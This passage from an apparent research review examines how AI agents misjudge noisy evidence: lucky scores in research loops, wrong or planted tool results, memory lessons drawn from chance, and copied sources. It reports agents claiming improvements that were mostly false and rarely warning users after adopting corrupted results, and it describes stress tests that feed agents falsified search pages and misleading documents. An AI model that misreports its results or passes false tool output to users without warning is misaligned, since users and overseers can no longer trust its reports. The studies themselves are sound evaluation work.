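Always choosing the peer with the better record can produce this error. If the agent asks each peer once, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better peer fails and the worse one succeeds. The better peer's recorded success rate is then 0%, while the worse one's stays above 0% however often it fails later. The agent therefore never asks the better peer again and can't correct its mistake.

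Fifty questions are too few to reliably distinguish a peer that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, so choosing the worse peer isn't by itself a sign of poor reasoning. Committing almost entirely to one peer is harder to justify. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to noisy early results, but that may not be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly all its questions to peer A even when that peer was right only 10% of the time, which could also result from a preference for the name "Peer A".

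A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for peers with few trials:

score = success rate + √(ln(number of rounds) / number of times asked)

After 20 rounds, a peer with 10 successes in 18 attempts scores 0.96 and a peer with two failures in two attempts scores 1.22, so the rule next selects the peer with fewer attempts.

Choi and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and two peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. In 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, the model mostly chose the worse peer over the last ten rounds, which is no better than chance. That share fell to 23% when the prompt included the formula and left the arithmetic to the model, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores and the model only had to choose.

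## Research agents that act on single noisy runs

A research agent tries to improve a program by editing it, running it, reading the score and deciding whether to keep the edit. The score can vary widely between runs even when the program doesn't change. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a model to click a filter on a job site, using the same recipe with five random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). On screens where the click was needed, the five versions made it 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. They estimate that with noise like this, a typical published improvement based on a single run would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. They dropped two of their own claims after repeating the training.

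### The winner's curse

Suppose a program's true accuracy is 80%, and the score from each run varies around that value with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An agent tries 16 changes, none of which has any effect, runs each once and keeps the one with the best score. The 16 scores average about 80%, but the highest is 81.8% on average, so the agent records a gain of 1.8 points that doesn't exist. This is the winner's curse, in which the option with the best noisy score has usually been lucky. Selection loss in assay campaigns arises the same way.

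For useless changes, the expected false gain is

false gain = c × σ / √r

σ is the standard deviation of a single run, and r is the number of runs per change. If each change gets one random draw from a standard normal distribution, c is the average value of the highest draw. It is 1.03 for 4 changes, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the false gain in points when σ is 1.

| Useless changes tried | 1 run each | 4 runs each | 16 runs each |
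|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Running each of the 16 changes four times takes 64 runs and still leaves a false gain of 0.9 points. Running each change once, then running the winner four more times and averaging only the new scores, takes 20 runs. This removes the false gain on average, because the new scores were not used to choose the winner.

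In practice some changes do help. If their true effects scatter around zero with a standard deviation of s, the best estimate of a change's true gain is

measured gain × s² / (s² + σ²/r)

With s at 0.5 and σ at 1, a measured gain of 2 points from one run suggests a true gain of 0.4 points. The same gain averaged over 16 runs suggests a true gain of 1.6 points. The size of the gain is the strength of the evidence and the number of runs is its weight, so an agent that treats the gain from a single run as the true gain is neglecting sample size. An agent that knew s and σ and shrank every measured gain this way would need no further correction for the number of changes it had tried.

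### What agents call an improvement

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, checked whether agents' claims about their experiments match the results. They ran no new agents, and instead analysed the logs of 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 runs the agent trained a small language model for a test, in 20 it improved a chip design (Chip-Bench), and in 8 it tried to beat a training-speed record (the nanoGPT speedrun). Their method turns each log into a network of claims and experiments:

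1. A judge model reads the log five steps at a time and picks out the agent's actions and statements, with an exact quotation for each. A program discards any item whose quotation isn't in the log.
2. The judge model answers narrow questions, such as whether an experiment tests a particular statement. It votes three times and the majority decides.
3. A program links the statements to the experiments. Only the result of an action that the agent carried out can support or contradict a statement.

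The logs also contain the actual result for 310 speedrun experiments and 150 Chip-Bench experiments. Shi and colleagues count an improvement as real if that result beat the run's previous best.

| Share of experiments | Agent called it an improvement | Agent called it no improvement | Agent gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, really an improvement | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| Chip-Bench, really an improvement | 29% | 20% | 31% |
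| Speedrun, a later experiment built on it | 91% | 20% | 33% |
| Chip-Bench, a later experiment built on it | 52% | 60% | 51% |

On the speedrun, a claimed improvement was much more likely to be real than a result the agent dismissed, but five out of six claimed improvements were still false. The agents built on nearly all of the claimed improvements, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments built on a false one.

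Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since re-running one speedrun configuration changes its result by more than most edits do. Suppose, for example, that one edit in ten helps and always looks better, while a useless edit looks better than an equally good earlier run half the time. Then only 18% of the apparent improvements are real (0.1 out of 0.55).

In Chip-Bench, improvements that agents claimed were no more likely to be real than results they didn't comment on, and agents built on them no more often. The grader was hidden, so agents may have relied on their own tests, which didn't match it. This makes Chip-Bench weaker evidence that agents overreact to lucky scores.

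The definition of "real" is also stricter than what an agent may mean by an improvement. An agent isn't wrong to call an edit an improvement if it beats the version it modifies but not the best result of the whole run. A result can also set a new best by luck. The sample is small, because only six speedrun runs and ten Chip-Bench runs logged the results needed. A model decided what the agents had claimed. Scoring the same records again changed the benchmark's scores by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.08 with another judge model, but that doesn't directly test how accurately the judge identified claims of improvement.

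### Agents that measure the noise first

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a speedrun, where the task is to train a small language model to a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Many of the agents did allow for noise. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it couldn't choose, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average loss was 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. If the noise follows a bell curve, that margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for one training run, so a single training run would have to beat 3.28 by about 0.004 to be equally convincing.

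The instructions gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss much less than switching seeds does. It could then detect smaller differences between two recipes by comparing them on the same seed, without using more compute.

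The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Weaker models often gave up on a whole family of ideas after one run. This is the same mistake as trusting a lucky score, but it is harder to notice because the model doesn't rerun the ideas it abandons, which could correct the mistake.

The better runs may have done better for reasons other than measuring the noise, since a strong model probably does many other things well. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising, so the winner's curse could also affect the comparison between models.

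### When the same test decides every round

Some agents revise their own instructions in a loop, keeping a new version whenever it scores better on a fixed set of questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran such loops with small Qwen models, which wrote four new versions per round. They then scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. Most of the noise in the loop's own scores comes from which questions are in the fixed set. In a set of 16, one lucky answer raises the score by more than 6 percentage points.

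The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. By the end, loops that selected rewrites using 16 questions overstated their accuracy by 13 to 20 points, and loops that used 256 questions overstated it by 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a published tool for optimising prompts, also overstated its results. With 16 validation questions in school mathematics, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse.

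One remedy is a stricter rule for accepting changes. In *PACE* (2026), loops that kept every version that scored better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes were not real improvements. Loops that used statistical tests accepted fewer than one change per run. But Hu and Tang found that, over whole runs, the rules they tried did no better than keeping every version that scored better. On one task, a standard significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement because it rejected good changes along with bad ones.

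They suggest that simple acceptance may be partly self-correcting. Once the loop accepts a lucky version, that version's inflated score is hard to beat, so the loop accepts fewer later changes. They did not isolate this effect, and it does harm if the lucky version blocks a better one.

Measuring a loop's progress accurately is easier than improving the loop. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 new questions, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop itself used. On average, the resulting estimates no longer overstated progress. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains.

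### Thresholds and re-runs of the winner

Setting a threshold requires an estimate of the noise. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes three identical runs of an agent on 51 tasks, which gave totals of 30, 30 and 31 successes. Although the totals were nearly equal, 20 of the 51 tasks changed outcome between runs. From these changes, the researchers calculated that one run on 33 tasks could reliably detect only a gain of about 25 points. Three runs lowered this to 14 points. By the same arithmetic, detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 25 runs.

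A common threshold for accepting a change is a gain of two standard deviations over the current best score. If that score is accurate, a useless change passes only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one passes is 31% with 16 useless changes and 90% with 100. A change with a true gain of one standard deviation passes only 16% of the time.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a compromise for a team of agents that all build on one shared best program. The system accepts a gain above two standard deviations immediately, but a smaller one must beat the best program again on a second seed. The system estimates the noise without extra experiments, so the rule adds at most one run per promising change. The rule is fairly weak, because even if the best program's recorded score is accurate, it still accepts a useless change about 26% of the time, compared with 50% when any gain on a single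 run is enough.

Jain and Linares (2026) combined all three remedies in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, where an agent tuned neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. They measured the noise by running a baseline on ten seeds, re-ran the leading networks on ten new seeds, and accepted a result only if its new average beat the baseline by two standard deviations.

In a docking task where lower scores are better, the network with the best single run scored 0.33. On ten new seeds it averaged 0.61, while another leading network averaged 0.38 and replaced it. The agent's search took 23 experiments, and measuring the noise and re-running these two networks took 30 runs.

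The re-runs mattered more than the threshold here, because both networks were far better than the baseline. The baseline was also about twenty times as noisy as the final network, so an agent that measures noise only at the start may later dismiss small but real differences between good networks.

Scores can fall on new seeds for reasons other than the winner's curse. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) re-ran six finalists from two search methods on ten new seeds per training task. Scores fell for all three finalists from one method and rose for all three from the other. The winner's curse can explain the falls but not the rises, and differences between the old and new seeds may have contributed to both.

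### Whether the score belongs to the idea or the program

Even a score that holds up on new seeds may be weak evidence of how good the idea behind the program is. That score is enough for an agent that only wants to reuse the code, but to build on the idea, the agent needs to know how well other programs based on it would do.

In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote fixed descriptions of ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as dropping uninformative inputs. DeepSeek models then wrote many independent programs for each idea, 3,048 in all, on 31 tasks with tabular data. In the main experiment, on 18 tasks, the researchers used five programs per idea to select a winner and twelve new ones to measure how good the idea was.

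The table shows how the winners did when the selection rule picked the idea with the best average over five programs and kept that idea's best program. The numbers are average gains over the baseline, in points of accuracy.

| How the model worked | Winner, selection data | Same program, final data | New programs for the same idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most four model calls | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
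| Open coding session | 1.48 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first column to the second includes the winner's curse, though the change of data may also contribute. The drop from the second column to the third is different. The winning program was better than the baseline on data that wasn't used to choose it, but much of its advantage disappeared when a model implemented the idea again.

These differences of 0.38 and 0.45 points come largely from a few tasks, and the median difference was only about 0.03 points for both ways of working. When Ning and colleagues kept only the programs from the open sessions that a judge model considered faithful to the idea, the difference was 0.33 points, and removing one task reduced it to 0.01.

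The audit's four main tests were inconclusive. Choosing an idea by the average score of five programs was not reliably better than choosing it by the score of one, and using the best score of three was not reliably different from using their average. On many tasks, all the rules did equally well. If the ideas are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm, however noisy the scores are. The audit is therefore fair evidence that a winning program's score can overstate how good its idea is, but not that this leads agents to choose bad ideas.

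It does show that new seeds can be the wrong thing to pay for. Between 69% and 83% of programs had the same accuracy on all three seeds, while programs for the same idea differed with a standard deviation of about one point. With J programs per idea and K seeds per program, the variance of the idea's average score is

variance between programs / J + variance between seeds / (J × K)

For the models limited to four calls, the fitted variance between programs was about 6.5 times the variance between seeds. Running a second seed therefore cuts the total variance by only 7%, whereas adding a second program halves it. Writing and checking a program took about 2.6 times as long as running one seed, and a second seed would have been the better use of time only if that ratio were above about 13. In the speedrun, however, changing the seed often changes the result more than an edit does.

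### Lessons that carry chance into the next decision

Many agents write lessons from their runs into a memory and read them before later tasks. A lesson from one unlucky run can therefore affect later tasks, and the memory may not include how little evidence supports it. The coin experiments showed that models can misjudge the strength of evidence even when given an accurate summary of it.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks. Each task had two tools and a log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The model read an account of one more run, whose outcome the experimenter had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory method. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the outcome of that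 run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

If a tool has succeeded in 216 of 240 runs, another failure lowers its success rate only from 90% to 89.6%, so it should hardly matter. After the better tool failed once more, models that read an irrelevant memory item switched to the worse tool 0.4% of the time. Models that read a lesson written from the failure switched 11.6% of the time, although the lesson contained no new observation.

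Individual models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The wording of the lessons doesn't explain these differences by itself, because two thirds of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a failure named the worse tool, but the model still chose the better one every time.

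Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, which ruled out this explanation, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was 18 points. Clear errors therefore make up a minority of the switching.

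Lucky successes by the worse tool had almost no effect. Models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant item. Three harmful lessons that Nakayashiki examined advised switching tools after an error within a run, but the reader applied this advice to the first choice of the next run. A lesson that restates the failure may also make one failure seem like two, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the advice.

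Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped and requires no extra runs. Instructions to judge a decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A second version, which was the same after success and failure and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki tested both only where failures were due purely to chance, so they might make an agent slower to abandon a tool that has stopped working.

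## One wrong or outlying tool result in a task of many steps

A lucky score is usually only a little too high, but a tool can also return something plainly false, such as an outdated name or a number with the wrong sign. Whether an agent should accept a result that contradicts its own answer depends on how reliable the tool is compared with the agent's knowledge. Suppose a model alone answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the tool's. If the tool is right 80% of the time and the two disagree, the model is more than twice as likely as the tool to be right (0.9 × 0.2 against 0.1 × 0.8). If the tool is right 99% of the time, it is eleven times as likely as the model to be right. So an agent that gives up a correct answer because of a wrong tool result may still have reasoned well.

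### A tool that stays wrong

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and made the tools return wrong results without warning the models.

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions using their own search queries. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. A plausible error might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one, while an implausible error might give the chancellor's name as "11".
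- **Sub-agent.** Agents asked a second model to summarise papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- **Code executor.** Agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor and reversed the sign in half of the problems. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 for plausible errors and between about 2 and 101 for implausible ones.

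The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer used the false content after a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same rate, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
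| Adoption rate, plausible error | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate, plausible error | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Adoption rate, implausible error | 12.6% | | 24.5% |

The averages combine models with very different results. With the code executor, Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 5% of the plausible errors and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60%. In a smaller search test with 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49% and 59% of the wrong answers and had override rates between 33% and 40%.

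Some of this trust is reasonable. A model that gets 85% of arithmetic problems right without tools should normally trust a working code executor over its own answer. But no working executor returns a negative number for a positive number raised to a power, so such a result is evidence that the tool is faulty, as the reading of 95 among the 70s was. Agents did react to this kind of evidence, adopting 56% of the plausible errors that kept the right sign and 15% of those that reversed it. They also adopted a smaller share of errors in addition (13%), which is easy to check, than in logarithms (57%).

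Agents may also resist a wrong result better when they can see the evidence themselves. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents answered questions about images using tools. When an agent had the right answer before a call and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

The way a result reaches the model can matter even more. Six models adopted the executor's wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but 1.8% of the time when the prompt presented it as information from the user. The instructions also differed, because the agents with an executor had been told to use it. The source made little difference for search results and summaries.

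### What agents did when they doubted a result

Agents often made more tool calls when the results were wrong, especially with the code executor, so they may have noticed that something was off. The reasoning of the two Qwen models that think before answering is fully visible. In 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong number from the executor, their final reasoning mentioned a conflict, and in 73% and 64% it even contained the correct value. (The judge also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts, so the first pair of figures may overstate real doubt.)

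Across search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without that model the figure was 1.5%.

Further calls usually couldn't expose the error, because Yang and colleagues corrupted every result in a run in the same way. A repeated search returned the same altered pages, and a new query returned pages altered to support the same wrong answer. A second request for a summary returned the same text. To the agent, several sources would have seemed to agree on the false answer. The code executor was an exception, because an agent that told it to print the number 1 would have seen the distorting factor.

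### What reduced adoption

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions with six models. The table shows the adoption rates for plausible errors.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
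| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Telling agents to compare results with prior knowledge worked best for search and summaries, but it also made them doubt correct results. When search results were correct, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, this instruction would raise overall accuracy only when search is wrong more than about 30% of the time. The instruction to verify did not cause this drop. It may also work better in practice, because here verification could only return the same error.

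Reliability labels on the search results had little effect. Agents adopted 74.9% of the wrong answers labelled highly reliable and 70.3% of those labelled unreliable. With numerical labels, they adopted 73.7% at a reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% at 0.10. If agents had treated these numbers as the chance that a result is true, the two labels should have led to very different decisions.

Training didn't solve the problem either. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful searches raised the rate at which it adopted the wrong result by 12 percentage points and lowered its accuracy by 11 points when the results were correct. Training three models on pairs of answers, where the answer marked as better didn't adopt the error, reduced adoption by 1 to 5 points, and only the largest reduction was clearly distinguishable from zero.

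The models seem to have the information they need to resist wrong executor results. A simple classifier that read their internal activity distinguished wrong results from correct ones almost perfectly in all three models tested. Steering that activity towards the pattern for wrong results generally reduced adoption. In Qwen3-30B, mild steering also improved accuracy when results were wrong, without reducing it when they were correct. The strongest steering lowered accuracy with correct results in all three models.

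### One wrong result followed by honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) reports much better recovery. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool outputs. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of error. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged, and in 54.8% it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71% to 78%.

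The most important difference between the two studies is probably what the tools returned afterwards. An agent in the HotpotQA runs could find the missing fact with its next uncorrupted search, but an agent in Yang and colleagues' experiments could search repeatedly and never see the right answer.

Several other differences also favour recovery in the HotpotQA runs:

- The errors included missing and obviously irrelevant results, which agents often noticed. They usually didn't notice fluent wrong evidence, the kind most similar to a plausible error in the other study.
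- Every run had succeeded before the researchers changed it, so the model was known to be capable of answering. This can't explain the whole gap, because the 56.4% override rate for search also covers only questions that the models could answer.
- HotpotQA is an old dataset, and models may remember some of its answers. A silent recovery could then come from memory and have nothing to do with later evidence.

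Neither study compared honest and dishonest later results on the same questions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, where they varied when the false information arrived. They gave 100 research tasks to agents that search many times and then write a long report, added documents that argued for a false conclusion, and counted how often the final report endorsed it. On average over six combinations of model and software, the report endorsed the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the documents arrived at the start, 44.2% when they arrived midway and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

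Later honest research therefore seems to halve the damage, but earlier honest research gives an agent little protection. The late documents came after a whole investigation's worth of honest results and still prevailed most of the time. The order of the evidence shouldn't matter to an agent that adds it up correctly. In the agents' defence, some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, which honest sources wouldn't mention, so in those cases the agents had little direct evidence against the false documents. Still, the same three models had all identified these documents as misleading when asked to check them separately with a search tool.

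### Honest results have to be looked for

An agent can't use a correct result if it never makes the call that would return it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tasks from chains of tool calls and made one call fail. Some failures were visible, such as a "page not found" error, while others returned wrong contents in the right format. Some disappeared when the agent tried again, and others were permanent. The table shows how many tasks two of the models completed.

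| | No failure | Visible error, gone on retry | Wrong result, gone on retry | Wrong result, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned about failures | 76% | 76% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned about failures | 69% | 65% | 43% | 34% |

When agents had no warning, a temporary wrong result, which a single re-test would have corrected, did as much damage as a permanent one. Agents coped far better with visible errors, which give them an obvious reason to try again. A general warning helped these two models a lot but made hardly any difference to some others. On tasks with a temporary wrong result, MiniMax-M2.7 completed 9.5% without a warning and 9.3% with one.

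In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found a similar problem in web research. They generated thousands of articles about invented people and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. Several independent articles supported each true claim. When the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search's results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, but they rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they stayed confident when they were wrong. They had to piece together the true answer from several articles, which may have made them more likely to accept a single article with a definite claim.

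### One outlier among several consistent results

No published experiment appears to have placed one outlying tool result among several consistent ones and varied the number of consistent results. The correct probabilities for such a test can be calculated. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each result is independently right 90% of the time. If one result supports the first answer, the second should have a probability of 50% when one result supports it, 90% when two do and 98.8% when three do. An agent that neglected sample size would give much the same probability in all three cases.

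Zhu, Li and colleagues varied the number on the other side by adding between one and five misleading documents to otherwise honest search results.

| Misleading documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that endorsed the false conclusion | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

The first document produced nearly all of the effect, and the next four added less than 4 percentage points. This looks like sample-size neglect, but there are other possible explanations. An agent might treat several documents with the same unusual claim as copies of one source, which would be sensible. Or the reports that did not endorse the false conclusion may come from tasks in which the agent never retrieved the documents, or had no use for their claim, however many there were. Google's Gemini Deep Research responded more to the number of documents. It endorsed the false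 conclusion 27% of the time with one document, 54% with three and between 50% and 56% with four or five.

### When the agent was already sure

A model can abandon a correct answer even after a tool result confirms it. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Without tools, the model assigned 99% probability to the correct option, which was that both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula were right. It then ran code that confirmed both, but switched to an option that contained only the number, reasoning that a single value was more direct, and assigned 99% probability to that option.

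They measured how often this happens by comparing the probabilities models gave to the answer options with and without tools, and estimated how strongly the tool's output supported the right answer. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, using a tool turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of cases where the model's own belief was stronger than this support, but in only 0.5% of the other cases. Part of the difference arises because a strong correct belief has little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. When they shuffled the changes in belief between questions of similar difficulty, belief in the right answer still fell from above 50% to below it in 10.2% of the first group, compared with 15.3% before shuffling. Starting confidence could therefore account for about two thirds of these reversals.

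Their account of belief revision is a weighted average:

new log-odds = (1 − λ) × own log-odds + λ × log-odds based on the tool

λ is the authority the agent gives to the tool. They prove that λ should be zero if the agent's own log-odds for the right answer are at least as high as the tool is expected to provide. But this holds only if evidence is averaged. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of an answer and the tool's evidence alone would justify 80%. With λ at 0.5, the agent ends up 95% sure. If the tool's evidence is independent, Bayes' rule adds the log-odds and the agent should become 99.7% sure. The formula may describe how models behave, but it isn't a good general rule for how they should.

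Zhao and colleagues also took misleading clues that had changed confident correct answers and put them in new prompts with different framings. Across three models, the clue changed the answer an average of 49.8% of the time when the prompt presented it as a tool result. Adding a note that limited the tool's authority cut this to 19.1%. Because the researchers chose clues that had already misled a model, the difference between the framings is more informative than either rate.

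### Deference to a graph neural network

Agents can also follow a tool so closely that they add nothing to it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models assign scientific papers to one of 40 fields. The models had a tool built on a graph neural network, which classifies each item partly by the items it is linked to. The model with 7 billion parameters gave the same answer as the tool 98% to 99% of the time. Its answers matched those it gave without any tool only 17% to 37% of the time.

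Larger models deferred to the tool more. Average agreement with the tool was 60% at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. But the smallest model was less accurate than the tool, so its disagreements with the tool were mostly mistakes and probably not a sign of healthy scepticism. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, larger models usually adopted fewer wrong results, though not with every tool.

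Following the tool was also better than ignoring it. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours belong to the same field.

| Neighbours in the same field | Agent without tools | Graph neural network | Agent with the network | Agent with neighbours' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 40% |
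| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 81% |

Wang and Vemuri argue that deference hurts performance because a simple lookup of the neighbours' fields beats the network in the last row. But a separate version of the agent had that lookup, so the agent with the network couldn't have used it. They also compare the agent with an ideal selector that picks a correct answer if any version of the agent found one. This selector is 12 to 22 percentage points more accurate, but the rules they could build from information available at the time would recover only a sixth to a third of that gain.

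The better evidence of poor judgement is that the agent usually stopped after reading the label. It could make up to six calls, and the tool also offered a score meant to flag items that the network had probably misclassified, but in 83% of cases the agent made only one call, for the label.

### Search and code affect confidence differently

Overreliance on tools should also affect how confident an agent is in its wrong answers, and the effect seems to depend on the type of tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to state its confidence when working without tools, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with a tool it had been trained to use. They averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

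| | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the tools' feedback, since a search nearly always returns some text that seems to support an answer, whereas code can fail or give a result that contradicts the model's reasoning. But the tasks differed along with the tools, so part of the difference may come from mathematics itself. Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, and a model whose programs keep failing has good reason to be less confident. Even when using code, the model was almost 90% confident in its wrong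 answers.

They then trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and honest confidence. A reward based only on the Brier score gives a correct answer with zero confidence no more than a wrong answer with zero confidence. Their version gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, and adjusts the score for confidence within those limits. Training with this reward reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68% while keeping accuracy competitive. The improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search, where results are noisier.

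## Reports that share a source

Ten web pages that agree may all repeat one press release. If the release is wrong, so are all ten pages, and their agreement shows only that many outlets copied it. Adding up log-odds is correct only when the observations have independent errors, and an agent's observations often don't. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies examined came from a shared news agency, a shared owner or syndication.

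Similarly, when one model answers the same question many times, its answers may all rest on one misconception. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) treats such answers as independent unless they share something, such as the opening of the reasoning. Independent answers are good evidence of what the model usually answers, even if that answer is wrong. Using different models doesn't fully solve this, because models that act as judges often share training data and failure modes, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Ignoring this overlap can produce confident errors, the paper reports.

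### What ten agreeing readings are worth

Suppose each reading is the true value plus an error common to all the readings plus an error of its own. One reading has variance σ², and the common error makes up a fraction ρ of it. This fraction is also the correlation between any two readings. Averaging k readings shrinks the separate errors but leaves the common one untouched:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

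The average of n independent readings has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent readings that k dependent ones are worth:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. Ten readings with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent readings.

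| Readings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

However many readings one instrument gives, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent readings, where ρ is the correlation between them, so the limit is 2 when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, going from 10 readings to 100 adds less than a fifth of an independent reading, while one reading from an unrelated instrument of the same precision adds a full one.

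For the noisy tool that measured a value of either 70 or 80, ten readings of 70 favour 70 by about 485 million to 1 if their errors are independent, but by only about 38 to 1 if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

An error shared by both measurements does less harm when the agent compares two things it measured in the same way, because the error cancels. This happened when speedrun agents compared recipes on the same seed.

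### Two sources and six reports

Shao and colleagues built a test in which the amount of dependence varies and the exact answer is always known:

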